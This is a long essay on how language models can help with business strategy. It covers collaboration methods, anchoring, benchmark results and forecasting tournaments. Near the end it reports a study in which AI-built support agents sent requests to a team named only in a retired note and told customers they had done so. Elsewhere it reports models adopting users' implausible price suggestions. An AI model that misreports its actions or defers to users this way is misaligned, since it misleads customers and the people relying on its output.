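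Later results have favoured Hunter. Felin and Holweg argued that models only repeat reasoning they have read. They cited research in which small changes to the wording of familiar puzzles made models fail, and ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third version of ARC with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

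Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because AI solved long-open problems in 2026. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026) that the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step. The model could not have repeated the answer from its training texts, because nobody had found it. Felin and Holweg had written that models do not reason and cannot produce new knowledge except by a random fluke. That is now false as a claim about all models, though they allowed in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they thought unique to people.

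Their account of learning probably went wrong because it covers only part of model training. Learning to predict text favours common opinions, but developers also give models problems with known answers and reward correct responses, even those that rarely appear in print.

### From proofs to strategies

Strategy has few known answers to train a model on and no equivalent of a proof checker. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems, then that month released hundreds of manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 of them. This is a remarkable result, and the low success rate of about one in eleven hardly matters, because mathematicians can check the proofs and ignore the failures. A firm with eleven plans, one of them brilliant, has no such way to identify the brilliant one, so it has to commit money to a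 plan and wait to see whether it works.

With a conjecture, somebody has also already stated exactly what needs to be proved. Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they credit the Wrights' success to finding the right three problems. Solving a famous conjecture doesn't test this ability. Nobody has told the payments firm whether its trouble lies in the software or the staffing. And while a proof follows from premises that have already been stated, nobody could deduce the coming budget freeze from the firm's files.

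How much these differences matter depends on the kind of strategy. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues sort strategic questions into four levels by the causal reasoning they require:

- **Prediction:** what will happen if present trends continue? A firm that expects sales to grow may hire more staff without knowing why they are growing.
- **Intervention:** what will happen if the firm takes a familiar action? The delivery company DoorDash might see that people with coupons buy more, but it needs to know which of them would have bought anyway.
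- **Extrapolation:** what would happen if the firm did something new to it that has worked elsewhere? Apple had success designing its own phone chips, and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops.
- **A new model:** what would have to be true for some quite different future to be possible? This is where firms invent new kinds of product or business.

Felin and Holweg's objection applies mainly to new models, and most decision documents contain none. The payments firm wants to know how often the service will fail next year, what extra engineers would achieve, and whether a vendor's product that suits other companies would suit this one. Splitting the service is rare for this firm, but many others have done it and written about the results. None of the firm's three options requires a belief that contradicts the evidence. A language model may still choose badly among them, but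 more likely because of missing facts and poor judgement than because it can't imagine the future.

Csaszar, Lee and colleagues leave open whether AI will get better at strategy by learning to reason about causes or in some other way. Even Felin and Holweg would accept a model as a sparring partner for rare decisions with large consequences. They also recommend that a firm adapt the model to its own documents and to its theory of how it creates value, though a person would still have to develop that theory.

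## Dividing the work between person and model

On the middle view, a person frames the problem and makes the choice, while a model asks questions, drafts text and looks for faults. Will Larson, who wrote a book on engineering strategy, explains the reasoning in *Foundation of collaboration (with an LLM to use a book)*. He expects anyone who asks a model to generate their company's engineering strategy to be disappointed, but he calls a model "an excellent companion" for someone developing a strategy. He was using 2025 models, and newer ones may disappoint him less. His working methods and those of others are still useful because they show how much of the framing a person keeps.

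### Letting the model ask the questions

A model lacks information that nobody has written down, and one remedy is to have it ask the person questions. In *Interrogatory LLM* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler describes telling a model to interview him before a complex task, such as designing a new feature. The model asks for everything it needs, and he answers what he can and names other sources for the rest. It then writes up the answers, and Fowler puts the write-up into the context of a new session, perhaps with a different model, for the next step. He first saw the technique described well on Harper Reed's blog. Reed insists that the model ask only one question at a time, and Fowler had to keep reminding it to do so.

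A model can also check the accuracy of a document, such as a software specification, by interviewing an expert. Fowler thinks this may work better than asking the expert to read the document, because people often find reviewing hard. He needs to write about a subject himself to understand it, but many people find writing very hard. Although AI prose makes him shudder, he would rather have their knowledge in that form than not have it at all.

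Being interviewed by a model may also make people more willing to take responsibility for the result. In *LLM Asks, You Write* (Chen, Rau and Ma, 2025), 16 people each produced two short pieces about everyday life, one by prompting a model for text and the other by writing it themselves with the model asking questions. When the model asked questions, they spent 57% of their time writing instead of 39%, felt more strongly that the text was theirs, and assigned the model less responsibility for it (an average score of 23 against 37). The sample is tiny, and people writing from their own experience already know the answers, whereas someone writing a plan often doesn't.

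At the payments firm, the head of engineering might answer a model's questions before she writes anything. If asked whether anyone has tried to split the service before, she will probably remember the failed attempt. If asked who would do the work, she may say that the engineer who knows the service best is leaving, if the engineer has told her. She can't mention the sales promise or the budget freeze because she doesn't know about them.

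Somebody therefore has to think of interviewing other people too. If a model went through the draft plan with the head of sales, the promise would very likely come up. The finance director may not be free to mention the freeze. A colleague might notice the director hesitate and so hold back the hiring option, whereas typed answers would give a model little sign of the hesitation. So the interviews would probably reveal the failed attempt and the promise, might reveal the departure, and could easily miss the freeze.

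### Co-writing and reviewing a strategy

In *Co-writing strategy with an LLM*, Larson answers the model's questions and then has it draft the whole strategy in stages. His example is a strategy for how a company should make software architecture decisions. He puts his own book in the model's context and has the model ask him questions until it can write a problem statement. After three questions, it wrote that some engineers felt excluded from decisions, others felt slowed down by long approvals, and a few opinionated people could overrule everyone else.

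The model then wrote an "exploration" of how other companies handle the problem. Several passages sounded reasonable but, as far as Larson knew, weren't particularly accurate, including those about two of Amazon's management practices. He researched the claims he couldn't vouch for and kept about half the text. He added that half to the prompt and asked for a diagnosis, which he edited to fit the company's circumstances. The model used the edited diagnosis to write the policies and ways to carry them out. Finally, it tidied the whole document, and Larson cut it down to what he would recommend.

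Each stage becomes the context for the next, so a faulty diagnosis ruins the policies that follow. Larson also warns of a sunk-cost trap, in which the writer accepts text as good enough because it already exists. He guards against this by holding the model's text to the standard he would apply to a colleague's.

This method gives the model more of the work than the middle view suggests. The problem statement came from Larson's answers, but the model drafted the diagnosis and the policies, and he credits it with "a reasonably good framing of the options". He is the primary author only if his edits amount to choices. If someone edited less carefully, the model would largely have framed and chosen the strategy. Larson's earlier advice to executives, in *The engineering strategy writing process*, was stricter: "Commit to writing this yourself!" He argued that nobody else in the company has the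 executive's perspective.

In *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, Larson kept more of the judgement for himself. He asked a reasoning model to look for reasoning errors and unsubstantiated claims in the finished strategy. It flagged that the policies might not follow from the diagnosis, that the exploration considered only companies where a policy had worked, and that several targets were arbitrary. Its most valuable finding was that the strategy had no testing plan. Larson's main complaint was that the model gave far too much feedback, so he picked the three points he thought mattered most and had it discard nearly everything else.

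He is certain that an organisation with enough senior engineers could produce a better strategy, but many organisations have only one such engineer, or none with time to comment on a draft.

### Writing the decisions first

Before the model revised the strategy, Larson told it how to deal with each of the three points. The company would measure how long the new review group took to answer requests for feedback, to find out whether the group was becoming a bottleneck. The model was to add a four-week pilot as a note below the policies, and to delete the arbitrary targets without suggesting better ones. Larson gave these instructions because, in his view, models follow explicit directions well but are "still missing your good judgment".

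Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, tested a similar division of labour with 285 students writing 1,000-word stories. At every stage, one group could only approve or reject what ChatGPT 3.5 produced. A second group devised the idea and the outline alone, then let the model draft and edit. A third worked with the model throughout. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the first group's stories 0.34 points below the second group's and 0.32 points below the third's. The more skilled writers lost the most from being limited to approving or rejecting.

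The two better groups did not differ significantly in quality. The experiment therefore supports keeping people involved in the early decisions, but it doesn't show that they must make those decisions before the model contributes. It also used a very old model and tested stories, which, unlike plans, nobody has to carry out. A much newer study of creative writing, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), also favours having a person write the plan, which steered the model towards the intended ideas while keeping the quality high and the texts varied. It suggests that where variety matters, a person should also revise last, so that AI editing can't override their changes.

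In *Writing with AI*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) describes in unusual detail how he and Claude divided the work on his essay. He wrote down 300 words of loose thoughts, and Claude turned them into a 660-word draft that mostly restated what he had written. He then asked it to check facts and propose ways to make the argument more concrete, and it suggested that he answer an essay by the writer Ted Chiang. The finished piece has about 3,000 words, of which perhaps 40 or 50 came from Claude. O'Reilly thinks it probably took him considerably longer than writing without AI.

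For essays like this one, O'Reilly mostly agrees with the people who want a human author. He delegates much more when less depends on his own thinking. He let ChatGPT condense a meeting with another chief executive and was happy to call ChatGPT the author of the notes. He once published an essay in which Claude wrote every word, but called himself the author because his requests had drawn it out. Overall, he fits the middle view, since he ties authorship more to choices and effort than to typing. He compares writing with AI to riding an electric bicycle that assists a rider who pedals, though he admits that AI also produces text when the person makes no effort.

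### Separate roles for proposing and choosing

In his 2023 essay *Role Architectures*, written when GPT-4 was new, the researcher Eric Drexler proposed a more formal division. He wanted to use models safely for consequential tasks even though they occasionally make serious mistakes, so he assigned proposing, evaluating, selecting, carrying out and updating a plan to separate roles. Models can propose plans, criticise them and explain how they differ, but "choice is a human function". One model can fill several roles with different prompts. Each role is a short task with limited inputs, and Drexler points out that even writing a long-term plan can be a short task.

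He thinks it is crucial that little depends on any single proposal, evaluation or action, so people should carry out a plan in small steps and revise it as results come in. At the payments firm, one model could write a case for each of the three options and another could list objections to all three before the head of engineering chose. If she chose to split the service, her team could move one small part first, and might run into whatever stopped the previous team while the firm had still spent little. A long vendor contract would be harder to divide into steps.

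Drexler wants people to choose among proposals, but he doesn't reserve the framing of the problem for them. He would welcome models that work out for themselves how to divide up the task. If models also frame the problem, a person choosing among five well-explained proposals may not notice that all five treat a staffing problem as a software problem.

*Beyond Black Boxes* tested a system with a similar separation of roles. In December 2024, 976 managers each wrote a strategy for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat, or with a system in which one GPT-4o assistant directed requests to two others, a theory generator and a coach. Experts who didn't know which was which scored both versions from one to five. Strategies revised with the ordinary chat improved by about a quarter of a point more than those revised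 alone, while the system with separate roles had no effect on average. Managers became more confident with both systems, even though only the ordinary chat improved quality on average compared with revising alone.

This counts against expecting much from separate roles alone, but it doesn't test Drexler's full proposal, because the researchers had cut their system from ten assistants to three, leaving out those that framed the problem and evaluated the theories. Experienced managers did improve their strategies with the three-assistant version, without becoming overconfident.

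### Anchoring on the model's draft

All these methods rely on people still being able to reject a model's framing of the problem after reading its text. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, makes that doubtful.

The most relevant experiment took place at the business school INSEAD. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) set out the design in advance in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. MBA students read a short case about a firm with falling profits, explained the causes and listed the firm's options. One group worked without a model, one used a model for both tasks, and one used it only for the options. The planned measures included the share of options that were strategic rather than operational. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports the results for 305 students. Using a model increased the number of options, but students who used one for both tasks showed less strategic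 focus, while those who used it only for the options did not. The researchers suggest that students anchored on the model's account of the problem, which limited their search for options. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less well supported than the finding that timing mattered.

Studies of editing describe how this could happen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), many beginners writing spoken descriptions of videos found an AI draft a useful start, but it shifted their attention from deciding what to describe to checking what the draft said. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found a similar shift in people using an opinionated writing assistant, from retrieving their own ideas to judging and elaborating on the model's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), seven of 12 interviewees looked at the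 source material only after the model had presented its plan and draft. An engineer who reads the incident reports after seeing the model's plan will probably look for evidence about the model's diagnosis before forming her own.

Expertise gives some protection against anchoring, at least over wording. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers changed AI-written abstracts by about 63 characters less than human-written ones, but that those with doctorates changed the AI's more. Light editing isn't always anchoring, since a good draft needs fewer changes. Experts also move towards advice after they have formed a view. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates before seeing an AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average (a weight of 0.51). That is sensible if the advice is as good as their own judgement but harmful if it is worse.

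When to bring in a model also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people decided a civic question from conflicting documents and justified their decision in an essay. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a model throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or never. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, people who began alone did better, and those who had started with the model also remembered less of the documents. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so people may not notice when a model has made their work worse. Most strategies allow more than 10 minutes, but a manager with a very tight deadline might do well to begin with the model.

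A changed view of the problem doesn't necessarily lead to a worse choice. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of strategy decisions watched pitches from two start-ups and predicted which would succeed. Those with GPT-4o considered more kinds of strengths and weaknesses, but in less detail. Without a time limit, 66% of them chose correctly, compared with 62% of those without the model. With a time limit, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the model's users reported more information overload and a weaker sense that the analysis was their own. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, so the result may not hold for other choices.

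Another reply is that the right kind of draft can help people find out what they want. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that models produce deliberately rough drafts, such as an outline or a sample paragraph, with comments marking what the model is unsure about. People may find it easier to throw out part of an outline than to challenge a polished plan, but an outline can still contain the wrong diagnosis.

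The evidence favours a person writing down the problem before reading the model's version, at least when there is time. But a model that is shown the person's version may defer to it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that models recommended prices closer to one the user had suggested. After a single "Are you sure?", Claude often adopted even an implausible suggestion, while ChatGPT revised its answer more cautiously. The head of engineering would therefore do best to write her own diagnosis first, then ask the model to criticise all three options without telling it which one she prefers.

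## How well models choose between business strategies

Three studies from 2026 tested, without relying on investors' opinions, whether models choose business strategies well. In each study, the researchers decided beforehand what the choice was about. The best models beat managers and investors at predicting which new ventures would raise the most money. Several of the newest models did worse than business students at running a simulated battery company. Small models that divided a company's budget among its units produced workable plans, but the plans often moved too little money.

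### Predicting which ventures will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had 19 models and two groups of people predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that entrepreneurs hope to make. All 30 projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned about them from that data. The models and people made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

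The people and the models worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign pages. Each summary described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the product's name, the money raised so far and any comments from backers, which made the campaigns hard to look up. The summaries also lacked the pictures that real backers see, which may have handicapped the people more than the models.

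A model compared two projects at a time, wrote about 300 words of analysis and named a winner. The 30 projects formed 435 different pairs. The order in which a model reads two options can affect its answer, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Each project took part in 58 of these, and the number it won determined its place in the model's ranking.

The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among the 346 managers. Each manager made three comparisons, and so saw at most six projects, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects on paper. They were filmed as they did so and could not use AI or search engines. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme and had worked in fields such as venture capital and consulting.

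The researchers scored each ranking of the 30 projects by its Spearman correlation with the real result, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, did best with 0.74, typically misplacing a project by about six places. The best investor scored 0.45, or about nine places, and random guessing would miss by about 12. The worst investor scored 0.04 and the pooled managers 0.19, neither clearly better than guessing. Most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, while Anthropic's Claude models were near the bottom of the models.

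Another way to read these rankings is to count the pairs they put in the right order. Gemini ordered 79% of them correctly, or about 344 of the 435. The best investor managed 67%, or about 291, and random guessing would get about 218. The university's press release, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), and the paper's introduction both give the best human result as three in five. The detailed results support 67%, so the gap between Gemini and the best investor is narrower than those summaries suggest.

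The 79% applies to a pair drawn at random from this batch, and many of those pairs were easy to rank because the projects raised anywhere from $10 to $481,926, with six raising less than $100. A firm choosing among serious options usually has to compare ones that are closer in quality. Even if the model were 79% accurate on each pair of the payments firm's three options, it would have to rank the best one above both others. If the two comparisons were independent, it would do so about 62% of the time.

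Gemini's lead over the pooled managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). That comparison also favors Gemini, which was the best of 19 models, because there were only three investors and a larger group might well have included a better one. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects with models alone. Scores were somewhat lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 versions again came near the top, so their success wasn't limited to the first batch of projects.

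Models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, tended to predict better. Scores on tests of broad factual knowledge and of programming had no clear relation to how well models predicted. Csaszar and colleagues take this as a sign that prediction depends more on reasoning across fields than on recalling facts. Their explanation is plausible but not established, since the sample included only 19 models and a small version of Google's Gemma model beat one with about seven times as many parameters.

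Investors mostly want to find the big winners and don't much care about the order of the failures. By that standard the managers did far better. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks and 19% for random picks. Eleven models also passed 83%. But this measure shows little more than who spotted two projects, a ring-shaped controller for computer users and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 78% of the true top five's money. A ranking that left either one out of its top five could reach two-thirds at most.

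#### Adding a person to the model

The result most relevant to the middle view is that averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. The researchers call this the "augmentation trap", in which a firm that has a person review a more accurate model's choices may end up choosing worse. Averaging the rankings of the two best models gave 0.77, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Pooling all the models did worse than using Gemini alone.

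This is a problem for anyone who thinks a person should always make the final choice, but the researchers only averaged finished rankings. No investor read Gemini's reasons and then decided whether to accept them. Everyone also had the same 500 words, so nobody could contribute a fact the model lacked. At the payments firm, the head of sales would be useful more for knowing what she had promised a customer than for her skill at ranking options.

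### Running a simulated battery company

The Kickstarter test required a single prediction, whereas managers make a series of choices and face the consequences of earlier ones. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a computer simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery company for eight years. At the start, about 80% of the company's revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor.

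Each year the model received sales figures, customers' preferences, research results and market news, and replied with 14 numbers and an explanation. For each technology, it gave a sales forecast, a price and the amount to spend on researching each of five features, such as how much energy the technology stores. Total research spending could not exceed 3% of forecast revenue, which was never enough to fund everything. A player who badly missed the sales forecast, or lost money three years in a row, was fired and the simulation ended.

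Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors can replace those sales, but only after several years of steady research spending that brings in almost nothing at first. A player who ignores supercapacitors can make good profits but end up with a company in decline, while one who invests too much in them too early runs out of money. Players usually do best by protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one.

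Many models' training data probably included material about this simulation. When the researchers asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing and changed every name that could identify the simulation. For example, they called the company EnergyCo and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". None of the six models could then give useful advice on how to win the EnergyCo simulation.

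#### How the composite score works

The simulation doesn't tell players whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald measured total profit over the eight years, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. They left that last amount out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They scaled each measure linearly so that the lowest result in the data became 0 and the highest became 1, then averaged the three numbers to get a composite score. A run with the highest profit but the lowest results on the other two measures would score only 0.33.

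The early models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the 249 MBA students whose past results served as a comparison, but several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They timed their prices and investments well enough to earn good profits from the old batteries and still build up the new business. Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated strategy, for example, was to defend the core business while making measured progress with the new technology.

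The trend then reversed when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the student average. The newer models' weakness was in investing for growth, not in running the existing business. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits but put too little into supercapacitors, so they had little revenue from them at the end. GPT-5 at one point stopped all research on the new technology, citing "long lead times" and a poor fit with what customers currently wanted. Some of these models also lost the job early, which lowered their total revenue, but GPT-5 and o3 showed the same pattern of high profit and low growth in an easier mode where players can't lose the job.

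#### Whether the newer models chose badly

Part of the decline depends on how the score is calculated. Two of its three parts measure revenue, and those two had a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs. A model that aimed for profit was therefore bound to score badly, although it was instructed only to make the year's strategic decisions. A board that wanted steady profits might have preferred GPT-5 to o3-mini.

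To check whether the newer models had misunderstood the goal, Allen and McDonald reran the test with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the older, lighter models had with the original wording, so misunderstanding the goal explains only part of their poor performance. With the new instructions, o3-mini, the previous winner, spent so much on supercapacitors that it lost the job early. A firm that picked o3-mini for its high score could have got a very different strategy by adding a few words to the request.

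The comparison with students is also loose, as Allen and McDonald acknowledge. The students played in their own time as part of a course on innovation, which covered this problem of old and new technologies and probably led them to expect it. The simulation's lesson, which they had already studied, also has exceptions, since many promising technologies never pay off in real markets and a manager who refuses to fund them is sometimes right. In this simulation, the designers had decided in advance that supercapacitors could succeed. This one case shows that GPT-5 was too cautious here, but it can't show whether the model is too cautious in general.

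The last of these runs took place in December 2025. Today's models are much more capable on most other tests, but they may not do better on this one. Up to o4-mini, models that answered more science questions correctly also tended to run the battery company better, but among later models, those that answered more correctly tended to run it worse. A firm can't safely assume that a model that has improved at science or programming has also improved at dividing a research budget.

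### Moving money between business units

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found models too cautious, though its evidence is weaker. Its test, CEO-Bench, puts a model in charge of an invented company with several business units. The model reads the company's accounts, its past decisions and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It then decides how much capital to move, from which units and to which others, and gives its reasons. The test has 13 scenarios across seven companies.

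Fixed rules score each plan on four equally weighted questions: whether it obeys the limits, weighs the advisers' views, takes past decisions into account, and is as bold as suits the company's condition. Every model produced a valid plan in at least 11 of the 13 scenarios. All five models scored lowest on boldness, at 58 to 70 out of 100. The most common fault, in 21 of the 65 plans, was moving too little money.

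One company had 8.2 months of cash left, heavy debts and a unit in a fast-growing market. The head of marketing wanted to move 20–25% of capital into the unit before the opportunity passed. The head of finance warned that a large shift could alarm the lenders, and the head of technology said the unit could absorb only six percentage points until it had better infrastructure. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the head of marketing, moved 21% and scored 54. Nemotron-9B moved 6%, within the head of technology's limit, but scored only 61 because the scoring rules penalized so small a shift as too timid.

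Many managers would have made the same choice as Nemotron, and no outcome shows that it was wrong. Dai and colleagues decided in advance which amounts were acceptable, drawing on research that links large shifts of capital to better company performance. Their rules were also stricter about timidity when a company needed to change than about boldness when it needed stability. So the finding that models are too timid partly reflects the researchers' own judgment of how bold to be.

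The researchers also report that models which engage more deeply with conflicting advice tend to be less decisive, but their averages don't show this. The two models that scored highest for weighing advice, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-27B, also scored highest for boldness. The claim rests more on individual cases, such as a company whose growth unit had just lost 35% of its market. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron pulled out quickly and scored 88 and 82, while Gemma hedged and scored 71. A simple rule works well when the signal is clear, but it would probably fail in a more ambiguous case.

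CEO-Bench also provides little evidence about the models that firms would use for strategy, because Dai and colleagues tested small or light models. They ran each model only once per scenario, so another run might have produced different plans, and they had no human managers for comparison. Their results do show a fault worth checking for in stronger models, which is that a model can obey every constraint and acknowledge every adviser but still write a plan that changes almost nothing.

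### Models against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments give a more current picture because they run several times a year, and their questions have definite answers. The forecasting website Metaculus has run a series in which AI programs, called bots, compete with ten professional forecasters. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, does the same for the professionals, and compares the two teams on each question. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie.

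| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

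These bots are systems built around one or more models. The spring winner searched for news in several ways at once, used several models and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus also entered simpler bots of its own, which each gave one model a standard prompt and a summary of the news. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these simpler bots reached the top ten. A manager who types a question into a chatbot probably won't get an answer as accurate as the best systems give.

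ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar result but is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction. A system from the company Cassi AI had overtaken them on questions taken from prediction markets. Those questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to strategy than questions about the next value in an economic data series.

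Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also complain that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that if enough systems try often enough, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

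Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its criticisms are fair. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the average squared error on market questions as 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Those scores are equivalent to missing every question by about 20 and 24 percentage points. The July result superseded that gap, but it used the same old human forecasts. The Metaculus results are more convincing because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

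In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament scores support his view. On questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters, so they very probably forecast better than most managers.

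However, forecasting well isn't enough to make a good strategist, because a manager also has to decide when to invest in something unlikely. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for predicting whether a company will file some papers by March, but in the battery simulation, a player who expected things to stay as they were would have kept funding the old batteries and missed the new market.

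### Ranking options and framing the problem

In all these tests, someone else had already framed the problem. In the Kickstarter tournament, the models received 30 finished proposals and one question about them. In the battery simulation, they could fill in 14 boxes but could not sell the company, find a partner or question whether it should make batteries at all. The models in CEO-Bench wrote their own plans, but they could only move money among units and within limits that the researchers had set. Even a forecasting question comes with rules that define exactly what counts as a yes.

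Csaszar and colleagues accept this limit. They say their evidence is about evaluating options, and that people may contribute most before and after that step, by framing the question, gathering the information and acting on the forecast. They recommend models mainly as a first filter when there are too many proposals for people to read, such as proposals for start-up funding, acquisitions or research projects. Csaszar told Smelser that he does not claim strategy has reached its "chess moment", a reference to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

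The limit matters because ranking options can't produce a better plan than the best one on the list. A model might correctly rank the payments firm's three options and still leave the firm with a poor plan, if the best answer was to retire a little-used feature that causes most of the failures and nobody had listed it. A model might well suggest this if asked an open question. These studies didn't test how well models frame problems, so they don't show that models do it badly.

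Framing is also much harder to score. A Kickstarter project raises the same amount whoever predicts it, so researchers can compare many predictions with one result. A firm that sees its trouble as a staffing problem will hire engineers, and nobody will find out what would have happened if it had treated the trouble as a software problem. The result also depends on how well the firm carries out its choice, whereas Kickstarter forecasters don't have to carry out the projects they predict. Splitting the payments service may be a good choice for a capable team but a bad one for a team about to lose its best engineer.

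A firm can still use models' strengths by turning parts of its decision into questions with clear answers. The head of engineering could ask how likely her team is to move the first part of the service within three months, or how likely the vendor's product is to handle the load of the year's busiest day in a trial. A good AI forecasting system may well answer these more accurately than she would, and the firm would soon find out whether it was right. Somebody would still have to think of the right questions and decide how much delay or risk to accept. The three-month estimate could also be badly wrong if nobody had told the system that the team's best engineer was leaving.

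## How the contents of the context shape a plan

A model that reads only the payments firm's incident reports will probably write a different plan from one that reads only its budget. Context composition means which material is in the context, in what proportion and order, and what is missing from it. Poor composition can spoil a plan in five ways:

- The context lacks a fact that matters, often because the fact is tacit knowledge.
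- Irrelevant material distracts the model.
- The context is so long that the model reasons less well.
- The important fact is in a part of the text that the model uses less.
- A superseded decision still looks current.

Models have improved unevenly on these problems. The strongest models of 2026 usually find a plainly stated fact in a long text, and they ignore most material that is obviously irrelevant or out of date. They still do badly when the fact is missing, or when nothing indicates which of several records is correct.

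### Missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can leave a gap, write something plausible instead or, if it notices that the fact is missing, ask for it. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes an agent that had to respect two unwritten agreements between parts of a program. The agent never looked for them, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed anything missing. When knowledge is tacit, the agent sees nothing that would prompt it to search.

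Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in *Context2Agent Bench*. They had seven AI models each read an invented company's documents and build an agent to handle its customers' support requests. They then rewrote the documents in several ways, had each model build a new agent from each version, and tested all the agents on the same 67 requests. When they removed the deciding clauses from two policies, the share of requests the agents handled correctly fell by a median of 15 percentage points.

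One of the missing clauses had said which team handles audit log exports. Without it, an agent should have left the team blank or passed the request to a person. Six of the seven models built agents that got every such request wrong. These agents assigned the request to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told the customer they had done so. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, so the mistake isn't limited to old models. Planning may encourage it even more than customer support does, because plan templates have spaces for an owner, a budget and a deadline, and a model will usually fill them.

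Missing information was also the most common problem in *OptionWorld* (2026), which tested six AI systems as long-term personal assistants in a simulation. It accounted for 30.2% of the classified failures, and 46.3% of failures by Fable, an Anthropic model. But this category includes cases where a system read the facts but failed to combine or remember them, so more complete records would not have prevented all of them.

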